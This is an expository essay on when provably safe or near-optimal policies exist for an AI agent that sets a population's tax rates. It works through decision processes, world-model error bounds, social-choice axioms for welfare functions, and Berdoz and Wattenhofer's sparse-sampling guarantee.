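# When safe policies exist if safety means a population's welfare, and what errors in the reward model do to the guarantee

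## The question and the concepts it needs

An artificial agent that sets a country's income tax rate once a year decides on behalf of everyone who lives there. Each rate changes what people earn and what the state can pay for, which changes the options available the following year. Researchers who study such agents mathematically ask whether any decision rule can guarantee that the agent never deprives the population of an acceptable future, and how much of that guarantee holds when the agent can only estimate how well off people are.

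Agents of this kind already run in simulation. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) trained a planner by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. The planner set tax rates at the start of each of ten simulated years, in economies of four or ten artificial workers who gathered resources, traded and built houses. In one four-worker world, social welfare was 8% higher than under the Saez formula, a standard way to compute tax rates from the income distribution and how strongly incomes react to tax. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) used a language model as the planner and had it tax up to a hundred other language-model workers. *TaxAgent* (2025) describes a similar planner that also beat the Saez formula in simulation. Zheng and colleagues warn that their conclusions are not meant for any real economy. Outside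 simulation, the United Arab Emirates announced in April 2026 that it would run half of its government services on AI agents within two years, a plan that Ramos and Stojmenova Duh call reckless in *Beware of Government by AI*.

The simulations provide evidence only after somebody runs the planner and measures what happened. Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, a theoretical paper from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, argue that this is not good enough for a government. They note that under existing measures, a system counts as aligned as long as it shows no misaligned behaviour, and that a single bad decision at this scale could outweigh everything gained by automating. They want alignment that people can check before deployment. This requires a numerical definition of what the agent should achieve and an understanding, independent of the agent,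 of how its actions affect society.

### One tax rate a year, as a decision process

The standard model for such a problem is the Markov decision process. Its *state* is everything about the society that affects what happens next, such as incomes, debts and the condition of the schools. The *action* is the tax rate, or schedule of rates, that the agent sets. *Transition probabilities*, written p(s′|s, a), give the chance of each next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action, not on how the society got there. A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or the probability of each action.

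Each step also has a reward, which Berdoz and Wattenhofer define as the expected social welfare of the state that the action leads to. A social welfare function combines everyone's utilities into one number. Theirs is a power mean, a kind of generalised average.

The modeller chooses how long a step lasts, and that choice can affect welfare. In Karten and colleagues' simulations, workers needed about 120 time steps to adjust to a new schedule. The planner reached 62% of the best attainable welfare when it changed rates every 8 time steps, and 90% when it waited 128 time steps between changes.

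A toy economy with invented numbers illustrates the remaining concepts. Suppose society can be *steady* (welfare 6 a year), *stagnant* (3), *booming* (9) or *depleted* (2). From the steady or stagnant state, a middle tax rate leads to the steady state, a high rate to stagnation and a low rate to a boom. The boom runs down everything that taxes used to pay for, so society then becomes permanently depleted, whatever the tax rate.

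The agent compares whole futures by adding up welfare over all coming years, multiplying each successive year's welfare by a further *discount factor* γ, a number below 1. With γ = 0.9, the first year counts fully, the second 0.9 and the third 0.81, so a constant welfare of 6 adds up to 6/(1 − 0.9) = 60. Berdoz and Wattenhofer justify discounting by the human preference for immediate reward; it also keeps an endless sum finite. Karten and colleagues don't need discounting for that because their simulation stops after a fixed number of steps, and they leave it out. The choice of γ strongly affects how much the distant future counts. Years after the fiftieth carry about half a percent of the total weight at γ = 0.9 and about 60% at γ = 0.99.

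The *value function* V^π(s) is the expected discounted welfare from state s onward under policy π. The *action value* Q^π(s, a) is the same sum for an agent that takes action a now and follows π afterwards:

Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected V^π of the next state)

Here r(s, a) is the reward, and a star marks the best that any policy could achieve. V*(s) is therefore the optimal welfare of state s, and Q*(s, a) is the most welfare still possible, including this year's reward, once the agent has chosen a. In the toy economy, V* of the steady state is 60, reached by choosing the middle rate every year. Q* of the low rate there is 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 27, since 20 is the most that any policy can achieve in a society heading for depletion. Q* of the high rate is 3 + 0.9 × 60 = 57, since a stagnant year reduces welfare but the agent can recover from it.

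### Three demands on the agent

One could ask such an agent to do the best possible, to deliver an acceptable level of welfare, or only to avoid making an acceptable level unattainable. A policy can meet one of these requirements and fail another. The table shows four policies that start from the steady state.

| Policy | Discounted welfare it delivers | V* of the state it enters first |
|---|---|---|
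| Middle rate every year | 60 | 60 |
| High rate when steady, middle rate when stagnant | 44 | 60 |
| High rate every year | 30 | 60 |
| Low rate every year | 27 | 20 |

In this example, the welfare floor, or minimum acceptable discounted welfare, is 40, equivalent to a constant 4 a year. If the agent must come within a small margin of the best possible welfare, only choosing the middle rate every year qualifies. If it must deliver at least the floor, the alternating policy also qualifies. If it only has to keep the floor attainable, even choosing the high rate every year qualifies, although the people living under it get 30, because a better policy could take over at any time and still achieve 60.

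The low rate fails all of these tests, although it gives the best first year this economy can offer. Berdoz and Wattenhofer have this pattern in mind when they describe a destructive state as one that may bring high immediate satisfaction although no policy can reach the floor from it. A policy can even meet the floor counted from today and still lead to a state from which no policy can meet it. If the floor is lowered to 25, the low rate meets it with a total of 27, but it leads directly to a state from which no policy can deliver more than 20.

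Berdoz and Wattenhofer define a safe policy as one that keeps the floor attainable, in expectation and with high probability. The summary on their web page describes a stronger property, that every action of a safe policy "maintains social welfare above a specified threshold". The paper's definition requires only that the floor remain attainable, so it would allow the high rate despite the stagnation.

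### What the agent has to estimate

The transition probabilities and welfare numbers were given in the toy economy, but a real agent has neither. In the slides for their talk, Berdoz and Wattenhofer reduce the theoretical role of government to two tasks: predicting the effect of each possible course of action and selecting the one that maximises welfare. The agent can make mistakes in either task.

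It needs a *world model*, an estimate p̂ of the true transition probabilities p, to make the prediction. Berdoz and Wattenhofer allow this model to come from economic theory, data, rules of thumb or a mixture, but not from experiments on the society itself, since a government cannot try out ruinous tax rates to learn their effects. The planner of Zheng and colleagues could explore freely because its world was a simulator. If that simulator were applied to a real country, it would be a world model whose error nobody has measured.

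The usual yardstick for this error, and the one in which Berdoz and Wattenhofer state their bounds, is the Kullback–Leibler or *KL divergence*. It is the average, over what really happens, of the logarithm of the true probability divided by the estimated one. Suppose the middle rate in truth carries a 10% risk of stagnation and a 90% chance of a steady year, while the model puts the risk at 5%. Then

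KL(p‖p̂) = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.95) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) ≈ 0.021 nats,

a nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Identical distributions have a divergence of zero. A model that put the risk at 1% would score 0.14, and a model that ruled stagnation out altogether would score infinity, so the measure is hard on overlooked dangers. It is also lopsided: with the two distributions swapped, the 0.021 becomes 0.017.

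The divergence is useful because it limits how wrong a forecast can be. Berdoz and Wattenhofer prove that if the divergence is at most d, the true and forecast averages of any bounded quantity differ by at most twice the quantity's range times √(d/2). For larger d, a second expression keeps the bound from growing without limit. In the example, next year's welfare lies between 3 and 6, so the bound is 2 × 3 × 0.102, or about 0.61. The actual error is 0.15, since the forecast average is 5.85 and the true average is 5.7. The bound is about four times the actual error, which is reasonable given that it requires no knowledge of where the model is wrong, but the excess accumulates when the agent plans over many years.

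To make the selection, the agent needs a measure of how good each state is for people. In Berdoz and Wattenhofer's approach, the agent draws possible next states from the world model, a sample of people (the assessors) report their utility in each, and the agent averages the resulting welfare over those states.

Language-model developers usually use a different method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and much of the trouble with estimated welfare starts there. People compare two outputs, or two stretches of behaviour, and say which they prefer. Developers fit a function to these answers so that the preferred item tends to get the higher score, then use this *learned reward model* in place of the people. In the last step, an algorithm gradually adjusts the policy to score higher. In the objective given in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*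 (2025), the algorithm maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence between the new policy and a *reference policy*, usually the model as it stood before this training. A larger β penalises divergence from the reference policy more heavily. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the method back to comparisons of short behaviour segments in Atari games and simulated robotics, so it is not limited to text, and one could fit a reward model to citizens' comparisons of two possible years under two tax rates. The last step uses the learned scores without checking true welfare, so if the fitted function overrates booms, the training pushes the policy toward booms. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the policy directly on the preference data (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025), but they still depend on what the comparisons measured.

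### Existence, computation and verification

A safe or near-optimal policy *exists* if at least one policy meets the demand. In the toy economy, we can check this by comparing V* with the demand. V* of the steady state is 60, so some policy delivers 40 from there, but no policy does from the depleted state. We can always check existence this way when the number of states is finite, the probabilities are known and the present state is fully observed, because standard methods can then compute V*.

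It is harder to determine whether a good enough policy exists when the agent sees only part of the state. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) reports a 1999 theorem by Madani and colleagues that, if such an agent may vary its rule over time, no algorithm can decide in every case whether some policy reaches a given level of discounted performance. If the rule must stay the same over time, the problem is decidable but NP-complete, so no fast method is known for all cases. Choosing better instruments is not a general solution, because *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?* (2024) proves that one cannot in general decide whether some limited set of observations would make the target reachable. These limits matter for a tax agent because the planner in *The AI Economist* could see trades but not how skilled each worker was, and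 real tax authorities are hardly better placed. Berdoz and Wattenhofer assume that people can observe and evaluate the entire state when they report their utilities, and they leave partial observation to future work.

A policy may exist without anyone being able to compute it. It is a textbook fact that an optimal policy exists in Berdoz and Wattenhofer's setting under mild technical conditions. The "existence" in their title refers to policies that an agent can work out from an imperfect world model and a sample of opinions. They call a policy computable if the number of calls to the world model and the amount of human feedback do not depend on the number of possible states, which for a society is usually infinite. Both can still be enormous, and Berdoz and Wattenhofer say they are not yet aiming for efficiency.

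*Verification* is the task of showing that a particular policy meets the demand. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) argues that no method can determine, for every AI system, whether it is aligned, but that people can still build systems that are provably aligned. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) is more pessimistic overall, but says that restricted systems may be easier to check. Berdoz and Wattenhofer either build a policy in a way that guarantees it meets the demand, or take an existing policy and block every action that they cannot show to be safe.

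A proof of this sort holds relative to a world model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) makes this explicit by splitting any such guarantee into a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that checks the system against both. Even with a flawless verifier, the guarantee can be worthless if the model leaves out the depletion that follows the boom. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) points to early work in which agents learn world models with a measurable error, but *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a survey of research needs, describes models fit for formal guarantees as still challenging to construct. Berdoz and Wattenhofer acknowledge that measuring the divergence between p and p̂ exactly requires already knowing p. In practice, somebody has to supply a cautious estimate of how wrong the model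 might be, and the theorems provide no way to check that estimate.

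## From individual utilities to one measure of social welfare

Every state in the toy economy had a welfare number. Real people have preferences between states, and a government agent has to turn those preferences into a single number. To do so, it must assume that numbers can represent each person's preferences, that these numbers measure something, and that one person's numbers are roughly comparable to another's.

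### Numbers for one person

The first assumption rests on a theorem by Gerard Debreu. Suppose a person can compare any two states (completeness), prefers A to C whenever they prefer A to B and B to C (transitivity), and doesn't abruptly reverse a preference when the states change slightly (continuity). Then there is a continuous *utility function* u that gives a higher number to the state the person prefers. Berdoz and Wattenhofer add the bounds 0 < U_min ≤ u ≤ U_max, so that nobody can be infinitely satisfied or dissatisfied.

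These conditions are demanding. A "state" here describes a whole society, so completeness requires people to compare any two societies, and many people would have no opinion on which of two unfamiliar ones is better. Someone who would not give up the smallest amount of liberty for any amount of income violates continuity. If liberty and income can both vary continuously, no utility function represents that person's preferences.

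Even where the theorem applies, the utility function u only ranks the states. Any increasing function of u represents the same preferences, so a person whose utilities in three states are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 could equally report their squares, 0.04, 0.25 and 0.81. Any claim beyond this ranking, such as that the second improvement is larger than the first, is a further assumption.

### What can be compared between people

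As an example, a three-person society has utilities (0.2, 0.9, 0.9) in the *unequal* state and (0.5, 0.6, 0.6) in the *even* state. Whether society should prefer one state to the other depends on how much of the information in these numbers is meaningful.

Sen (1977), in *On Weights and Measures*, describes the conditions economists put on social choice as ways of making certain information "inadmissible". To exclude information about utilities, we list the ways of rescaling them that should make no difference and require the social ranking of states to stay the same under all of them. A longer list leaves less information for the ranking to depend on. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, call such a requirement an invariance axiom and work out which social rankings satisfy each one.

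At the level with the least information, each person's utilities can be transformed by a different increasing function, so only individual rankings count. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem applies here. It concerns methods that rank the states whatever people's preferences are (universality), rank any two states using only information about those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives), and follow unanimous preferences (the weak Pareto criterion). With at least three states, the only such methods are dictatorships, in which one person's strict preferences always prevail. Majority voting fails because it can produce a cycle. Suppose one citizen ranks tax rates low, middle, high, a second ranks them middle, high, low, and a third ranks them high, low, middle. Then majorities prefer low to middle, middle to high, and high to low.

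Knowing the size of each person's gains on that person's own scale does not help. As d'Aspremont and Gevers point out, comparing one of a person's gains with another requires at least three measurements of that person's utility, and independence allows only two.

The impossibility disappears once gains are comparable *between* people. Moving from the unequal to the even state, the first person gains 0.3 and the other two lose 0.3 each, so total utility falls by 0.3. D'Aspremont and Gevers prove that if the ranking must also ignore people's names (anonymity), it has to rank states by the sum of utilities. They also state the standard objection, that the sum does not depend on how utility is distributed. Ranking by the sum does favour equal incomes among otherwise identical people if an extra euro matters less to the rich, but it adds no penalty for leaving one person at 0.2.

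If *levels* are comparable and gains are not, one can say who is worst off in each state but not by how much. Applying the same increasing transformation to everyone's utilities then preserves all the usable information. This permits the maximin rule associated with John Rawls, which ranks states by the utility of the worst-off person and so prefers the even state. d'Aspremont and Gevers characterise a refinement called leximin, which breaks ties by looking at the next-worst-off person. They find it extreme too, because the worst-off person's preference prevails even against that of everybody else combined, and they liken this to a dictatorship by whoever holds the lowest rank.

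If both levels and gains are comparable across people, the only rescalings still allowed are a shift and a stretch common to everyone. *Ratio-scale* comparability also rules out the shift, so zero has a fixed meaning and "twice as well off" makes sense.

The table shows what Berdoz and Wattenhofer list in their appendix for each level, assuming universality, independence, weak Pareto and anonymity. The last column adds other functions that meet the same conditions.

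| What is comparable | Rescaling that must not matter | Listed in the appendix | Also possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing between people | α_i + β_i·u_i, or any increasing function for each person | none | none |
| Gains | α_i + β·u_i | sum | none |
| Levels | the same increasing function for all | minimum, maximum | any other rank, such as the median |
| Levels and gains | α + β·u_i | minimum, maximum, sum | averages weighted by rank |
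| Ratios | β·u_i | every power mean | averages weighted by rank, among others |

The appendix does omit some possible measures of social welfare. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, restates his 1980 result that level comparability and anonymity together allow welfare to be the utility of the person at any fixed position in the order from worst-off to best-off. Under full comparability, he describes a wider class than the appendix lists. A simple member is the midpoint between the mean and the minimum, because shifting or stretching all utilities together changes it in the same way. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) likewise presents an alternative to power means, the Gini class, which consists of rank-weighted averages like this one and also contains the mean and the minimum.

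The shorter list needs one more condition, *separability*, which requires that people who are indifferent between two states not influence how society ranks those states. Ranking states by median utility violates it. Suppose two people have utilities (0.3, 0.7) in one state and (0.5, 0.6) in another, and a third person has the same utility in both. If the third person's utility is 0, the median is higher in the second state (0.5 against 0.3). If it is 1, the median is higher in the first (0.7 against 0.6). Berdoz and Wattenhofer define separability but don't include it among their requirements. They say that power means cover every case only under "additional small technical assumptions", but separability is a judgement about whose situation should count, and someone who cares about relative deprivation could reasonably reject it.

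The appendix also states a chain of implications backwards. Berdoz and Wattenhofer write that invariance under ratio-scale comparability implies invariance under full comparability, and so on down to invariance when only rankings count. D'Aspremont and Gevers give the implications in the opposite, correct direction. A ranking that is unchanged by every increasing transformation of each person's utilities is also unchanged when everyone's utilities double, because doubling is one such transformation, but the converse fails. Read literally, the appendix's chain, together with Arrow's theorem, would imply that every rule in the appendix's table is a dictatorship. The chain does hold as a statement about information, since utilities that can be compared as ratios can also be compared in levels and gains. The later theorems take the welfare function as given, so the error weakens only the argument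 for choosing a power mean.

The step from a social ranking to a welfare function needs a similar repair. Berdoz and Wattenhofer cite a theorem of Roberts for the existence of a function W such that society strictly prefers any state with a higher W. Hammond (2020), in *Roberts' Weak Welfarism Theorem*, gives a counterexample to the original version and shows that a slightly stronger continuity condition restores it. The condition holds automatically at every level of comparability in the table except the ratio scale. On the ratio scale, the theorem still holds if all utilities are strictly positive, because taking logarithms turns multiplication by a common factor into addition of a common constant. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's lower bound U_min > 0 guarantees that utilities are strictly positive.

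The theorem also involves a moral commitment called *welfarism*, under which anything not reflected in utilities can at most break a tie. If two tax systems leave everyone equally well off, W is the same for both, even if one relies on arbitrary confiscation. People who think rights matter in themselves will not accept W as a complete description of what a government should pursue.

### How much comparability is believable

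The economist Lionel Robbins argued in 1935 that comparisons of utility between people are meaningless. Roberts takes a more graded view, in which "A is better off than B" is easy to understand but "A is three times as well off as B" is much harder. This is a difficulty for power means, because all of them except the sum, the minimum and the maximum depend on the second kind of statement.

Knowing the order of people's gains and losses by size isn't always enough to tell whether a change raises total utility. One person's gain may be larger than each of two other people's losses but smaller than the two combined. Roberts proves that if society ranks two states using only the order of people's gains and losses between them, the only remaining non-dictatorial rule adds up the utilities of two people and ignores everyone else. Adding up a whole population's utilities requires fixing the size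 of each gain by comparing it with gains in other states, so the independence condition is looser in practice than its name suggests.

Sen's notion of partial comparability allows for imperfect knowledge of how people's utilities compare. It ranks two states only when every plausible way of scaling the utilities gives the same answer. In the example, the first person gains 0.3 and two people lose 0.3 each, so the sum favours the unequal state as long as each person's units are worth less than twice anyone else's. If the units could differ by more than that, the sum does not rank the two states.

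Another option is to fill the gap with a guess. Voting by *Borda count*, which gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it, amounts to guessing that every step in a ranking is worth the same. Language-model developers do something similar, probably without intending it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that under ideal conditions the usual reward model ranks answers by their Borda scores.

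### Power means and the choice of q

For N people with utilities u_1, …, u_N, the power mean with parameter q is

W_q = ((u_1^q + … + u_N^q) / N)^(1/q) for any finite q other than 0,

W_0 = (u_1 × … × u_N)^(1/N), the geometric mean,

W_−∞ = the smallest utility, and W_+∞ = the largest.

If everyone has the same utility, W_q equals that utility for every q. Otherwise, W_q rises with q, from the worst-off person's utility to the best-off person's. Here are the values for the two states.

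| q | Kind of average | Unequal (0.2, 0.9, 0.9) | Even (0.5, 0.6, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ | minimum | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| −1 | harmonic mean | 0.415 | 0.563 |
| 0 | geometric mean | 0.545 | 0.565 |
| 1 | ordinary mean | 0.667 | 0.567 |
| 2 | quadratic mean | 0.744 | 0.569 |
| +∞ | maximum | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Suppose the welfare floor for a single period is 0.55. Both states pass under the ordinary mean, only the even state passes under the geometric mean, and neither passes under the minimum. The even state passes for every q above about −6.6, and the unequal state for every q above about 0.04. When both pass, the even state ranks higher for q below roughly 0.15, and the unequal state ranks higher above that. Setting a floor of 0.55 without specifying q therefore leaves it largely unclear what the floor protects.

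Moving utility from a better-off to a worse-off person without changing their order raises welfare when q is below 1, more strongly the lower q is, and lowers welfare when q is above 1. Berdoz and Wattenhofer list the Pigou–Dalton transfer principle, which would exclude values above 1, but do not impose it, so their theorems cover an agent that prefers inequality for its own sake. They exclude only q = −∞ and q = +∞, because a sample of assessors can easily miss the worst-off or best-off person.

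A low but finite q is a sensible compromise between the sum and the minimum, but the resulting ranking depends on where zero lies. Suppose everyone adds 1 to their reported utilities, which changes no comparison of levels or gains. The geometric means become 1.630 for the unequal state and 1.566 for the even one, so the ranking reverses. Rankings by the ordinary mean or the minimum never reverse in this way. However, neither rule can become more averse to inequality as inequality grows, and Roberts shows that this limitation applies to every rule that needs only levels and gains. If such a rule ranks utilities of (8, 14) as exactly as good as (10, 10), it must rank (9, 12) and (6, 18) as exactly as good as (10, 10) too.

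### A floor needs more than a ranking

The theorems of social choice concern the ranking of states, but an agent in a Markov decision process adds up welfare numbers over years and takes their expectation, which requires more than a ranking. The geometric mean and its logarithm rank any two states alike, so the axioms give no reason to prefer one. But the choice can change which policy is better over time. Without discounting, a society whose geometric mean is 0.2 in one year and 0.85 in the next does better than one with 0.5 in both years if the geometric means are added (1.05 to 1), but worse if their logarithms are added. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's choice has the advantage of measuring welfare in the same units as individual utility, but their axioms don't require it.

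The same problem is more serious for the minimum. If people's utilities are comparable only in levels, squaring all of them doesn't change how the minimum ranks outcomes within a single year, but it can change which of two policies has the higher total of yearly minimums. An agent that maximises the discounted minimum therefore needs utilities to be comparable in gains as well as levels.

A floor on mean welfare requires still more information than a ranking by the mean, because adding the same amount to every utility leaves the ranking unchanged but can move the mean across 0.55 in either direction. Roberts observes that even full comparability of levels and gains is not enough to distinguish a society in abject poverty from one with unlimited riches, which is the distinction a welfare floor is supposed to draw. A ratio scale fixes zero but not the unit, so 0.55 would still have to be defined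 relative to something. Berdoz and Wattenhofer have people report within fixed bounds, but state that this does not make the reports comparable. One person's 0.55 may describe a life that another would rate at 0.3.

Roberts discusses money-metric utility as a possible measure of welfare. It is the income that would make a person exactly as well off under some benchmark conditions, such as a given state of health, as they are in the state being evaluated. A floor could then be an amount of money, which citizens could at least debate. Using this measure means assuming that people with the same benchmark income are equally well off, and a person with expensive medical needs that the benchmark leaves out would have reason to object.

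### The same people with the same preferences

Berdoz and Wattenhofer assume that the population, everyone's utility function and the welfare function never change. They need this assumption because a promise to serve people's future interests is not well defined if those interests can change in unknown ways. With it, the agent can add up welfare over time. At γ = 0.9, a constant 0.55 per period becomes a discounted floor of 0.55/(1 − 0.9) = 5.5.

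However, tax policy affects who is born and who moves away, and the mean can be misleading when the population changes. If the worst-off person leaves the unequal state, the mean rises from 0.667 to 0.9, although nobody who stayed is better off. If a fourth person with utility 0.4 joins the even state, the mean drops from 0.567 to 0.525, below the floor, although nobody is worse off and the newcomer may be glad to be there. The sum avoids both results but favours adding anyone whose utility is positive. A middle course counts adding a person as an improvement only if their utility exceeds some independent norm. Roberts connects this approach with ratio-scale comparability because the norm can serve as the zero. *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1999) surveys ways of extending utilitarian principles to populations of varying size. These questions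 cannot arise in Berdoz and Wattenhofer's framework, so the agent's guarantee does not cover policies that change who lives in the country.

The assumption that preferences stay fixed is just as hard to defend over decades. People get used to hardship, and if the worst-off person in the even state comes to report 0.6 instead of 0.5, measured welfare rises without any change in circumstances. Berdoz and Wattenhofer concede that the assumption is open to challenge and say it is unclear how to model evolving preferences. Kulkarni and Neth (2020), in *Social Choice with Changing Preferences*, study a decision process whose state is the current set of preferences, which each decision can change. They find conditions under which the agent's reward agrees with the utilitarian sum, but they also report that some standard axioms no longer make sense in this setting. The most prominent is the requirement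 to follow unanimous preferences at every step, since a planner who looks ahead can have good reason to refuse what everybody wants today.

Discounting can also let early good years offset a permanently bad future. A society that spends seven years at a welfare of 0.9 and then remains at 0.2 forever has a discounted total of about 5.65 at γ = 0.9, which clears the floor of 5.5. At γ = 0.99, where the corresponding floor is 55, it would need 69 good years. The safe-policy condition is stricter because it applies again at every decision, so it would rule out the step into permanent misery. Still, the choice of γ determines how bad a distant future can be without violating the floor. Berdoz and Wattenhofer justify discounting on the grounds that humans prefer immediate rewards, but that preference does little to establish how much weight later decades deserve.

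The order of the calculation also matters. The agent combines everyone's utilities within each year, then adds up the years. It therefore gives the same score to a society in which the same person is at 0.2 every year and one in which people take turns being at 0.2, although the second spreads the hardship over many lives. Someone who cares about how whole lives go would want to add up each person's years first, then compare people.

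Long horizons also change the choice between helping the worst-off and maximising the average. In *Policy Design in Long-Run Welfare Dynamics*, Wu, Abebe and colleagues (2025) compare a Rawlsian policy, which gives priority to those in greatest need, with a utilitarian policy, which seeks the largest immediate gain in welfare. They show that, under their assumptions, the Rawlsian policy leads to lower average welfare in the short run but higher average welfare in the long run, contrary to the usual view that it sacrifices the average.

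This is a theoretical result about two rules for handing out help, and it doesn't show that the minimum is a better measure of welfare than the mean. An agent that maximised the mean over a long enough horizon, with an accurate world model, would help the neediest first wherever that raised the long-run mean. The result does undermine judging a welfare criterion by its first few years. It also means that q and γ interact, because with heavy discounting an agent that maximises the mean may pass over the people whose early support would have raised the long-run mean most.

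## When a near-optimal policy for social welfare exists

The most demanding thing one can ask of the agent is that it come close to the best possible policy. Berdoz and Wattenhofer study this demand in what they call a *social Markov decision process*. This is their name for the decision process introduced earlier, whose reward is the expected social welfare of the next state:

r(s, a) = expected W_q(u(s′)), with s′ drawn from p(·|s, a).

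Their first lemma shows that a policy's expected discounted welfare then equals its value function V^π, so every known method for computing or bounding value functions also applies to social welfare. If individual utilities lie between U_min and U_max, with ΔU = U_max − U_min, then discounted welfare lies between U_min/(1 − γ) and U_max/(1 − γ), a range of ΔW = ΔU/(1 − γ).

A policy is *near-optimal* if, from any given state, its expected discounted welfare is at least V* − ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The paper calls such a policy "probably approximately aligned", or "approximately aligned" when δ is zero. δ bounds the probability of failure due to the agent's own sampling, such as drawing an unrepresentative set of assessors. Chance events in society, such as recessions that no policy could have prevented, are instead averaged into the expected welfare.

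In the toy economy, welfare ranges from 2 to 9 a year, so ΔW is 70 at γ = 0.9. If ε is 10% of ΔW, or 7, a near-optimal policy must achieve discounted welfare of at least 53 from the steady state, where the maximum is 60.

### How accurate the world model must be

Theorem 2 of the paper concerns any finite q. Let d be the largest KL divergence between the true transition probabilities p and the world model p̂ over all states and actions. If

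d < ε²(1 − γ)⁴ / (8ΔW²),

then a computable near-optimal policy exists, for any δ including zero.

Taken literally, the theorem requires only that some sufficiently accurate world model exist, and the true probabilities p always meet that requirement because their divergence from themselves is zero. The theorem is useful if we take p̂ to be the agent's actual model. If that model meets the condition, a policy computed from it is near-optimal in the real society. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an agent with a worse model may still govern well, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

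With ε at 10% of the range, the permitted divergence is 0.00125 × (1 − γ)⁴, which is 7.8 × 10⁻⁵ nats at γ = 0.5 and 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ nats at γ = 0.9. If a tax rate carries a true 10% risk of stagnation, the model must estimate that risk to within about 0.4 percentage points at γ = 0.5 and about 0.015 percentage points at γ = 0.9. The model from the earlier example, which estimated a 10% risk as 5%, has a divergence of 0.021 nats, about 260 times the limit at γ = 0.5.

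### How the planner chooses an action

Berdoz and Wattenhofer prove the theorem by constructing a policy. They adapt *sparse sampling*, a planning method from Kearns, Mansour and Ng's *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (2002). The original method needs a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a random next state. The adapted version uses the imperfect world model as its simulator and replaces the known reward with an average of what the assessors report.

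To choose a tax rate in the current state, the agent does the following:

1. For each possible rate, it draws K possible next states from the world model.
2. The n assessors report their utility in each of those states. The agent computes the power mean for each state and averages the results, which gives an estimated reward r̂.
3. For each rate, it also draws C next states from which to look further ahead. In each of them it repeats the whole procedure, with one year fewer to go.
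4. After H years it stops and counts all later welfare as zero.
5. Working backwards, it keeps the value of the best rate in each imagined state, averages these values over the C states, discounts the average and adds r̂.
6. It sets the rate with the highest total. A year later it starts again from whatever state society is really in.

In symbols, with h years left to look ahead,

Q̂^h(s, a) = r̂(s, a) + γ × (average of V̂^(h−1) over the C sampled states),

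where V̂^h(s) is the largest Q̂^h(s, a) over all actions and Q̂^0 is zero.

Each rate in the toy economy has only one outcome, so the scores can be worked out by hand. Looking one year ahead from the steady state, the planner scores the low rate at 9, the middle rate at 6 and the high rate at 3, so it chooses the boom and the permanent depletion that follows. Looking two years ahead, it scores the low rate at 9 + 0.9 × 2 = 10.8 and the middle rate at 6 + 0.9 × 9 = 14.1, because it plans to set the low rate in the second year. It therefore sets the middle rate. In the second year it looks two years ahead again, finds the same scores and makes the same choice, so the boom never arrives. Planning afresh each year removes much of the harm done by a short horizon, provided that the horizon reaches the first bad consequence. If the depletion took ten years to appear, a planner that looked eight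 years ahead would not foresee it and would still choose the boom.

A finite sample can be enough even when a society has infinitely many possible states, because the planner only needs averages over the distribution of next states. Kearns and colleagues explain that a small sample can estimate such an average well even if it represents the distribution itself very poorly. The tree of imagined futures can therefore cover a vanishing fraction of all possible futures, and its size doesn't depend on the number of states.

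### The six sources of error

The proof compares the planner's estimate Q̂^h(s, a) with the true optimal value Q*(s, a) and divides the difference between them into six parts. In the table, d is again the model's largest divergence and β is an error allowance the agent can set.

| Term | What it compares | Upper limit | What shrinks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z₁ | Welfare among the assessors and in the whole population | β, with high probability | More assessors (n) |
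| Z₂ | Next year's average welfare under p̂ and under p | 2ΔU√(d/2) | A better world model |
| Z₃ | Average welfare over K sampled states and over all states under p̂ | β, with high probability | More sampled states (K) |
| Z₄ | Average of V* under p̂ and under p | 2ΔW√(d/2) | A better world model |
| Z₅ | Average of V* over C sampled states and over all states under p̂ | β/γ, with high probability | More sampled states (C) |
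| Z₆ | V* in the sampled states and the planner's estimate of it | The total error one level further down | Everything above, and a greater depth (H) |

More assessors and more computing can make Z₁, Z₃ and Z₅ arbitrarily small, but they don't reduce Z₂ and Z₄, because more samples from a wrong model only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number. Data about the real society could reduce these two terms by improving p̂, but the agent is not allowed to experiment to get such data.

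The factor (1 − γ)⁴ in Theorem 2 comes from adding up Z₂ and Z₄. At a single level of the tree, Z₂ + γZ₄ is at most 2ΔW√(d/2). Each level inherits the error of the level below it, discounted by γ, which multiplies the total by at most 1/(1 − γ). Then the agent acts on its estimates. If every estimate may be off by α, it can overrate a bad action by α and underrate the best one by α, so a single choice can cost 2α. Making such a choice every year costs up to 2α/(1 − γ). Altogether, the error of the world model can cost

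√(8d) × ΔW / (1 − γ)²,

and requiring this to be less than ε gives the condition of the theorem.

The rest of ε is available for the errors that the agent controls. Theorem 3, which states the full construction, first sets aside a small amount for the distant future, then divides what is left equally among the assessors, the two kinds of sampling and the cut-off at depth H.

### What the guarantee costs

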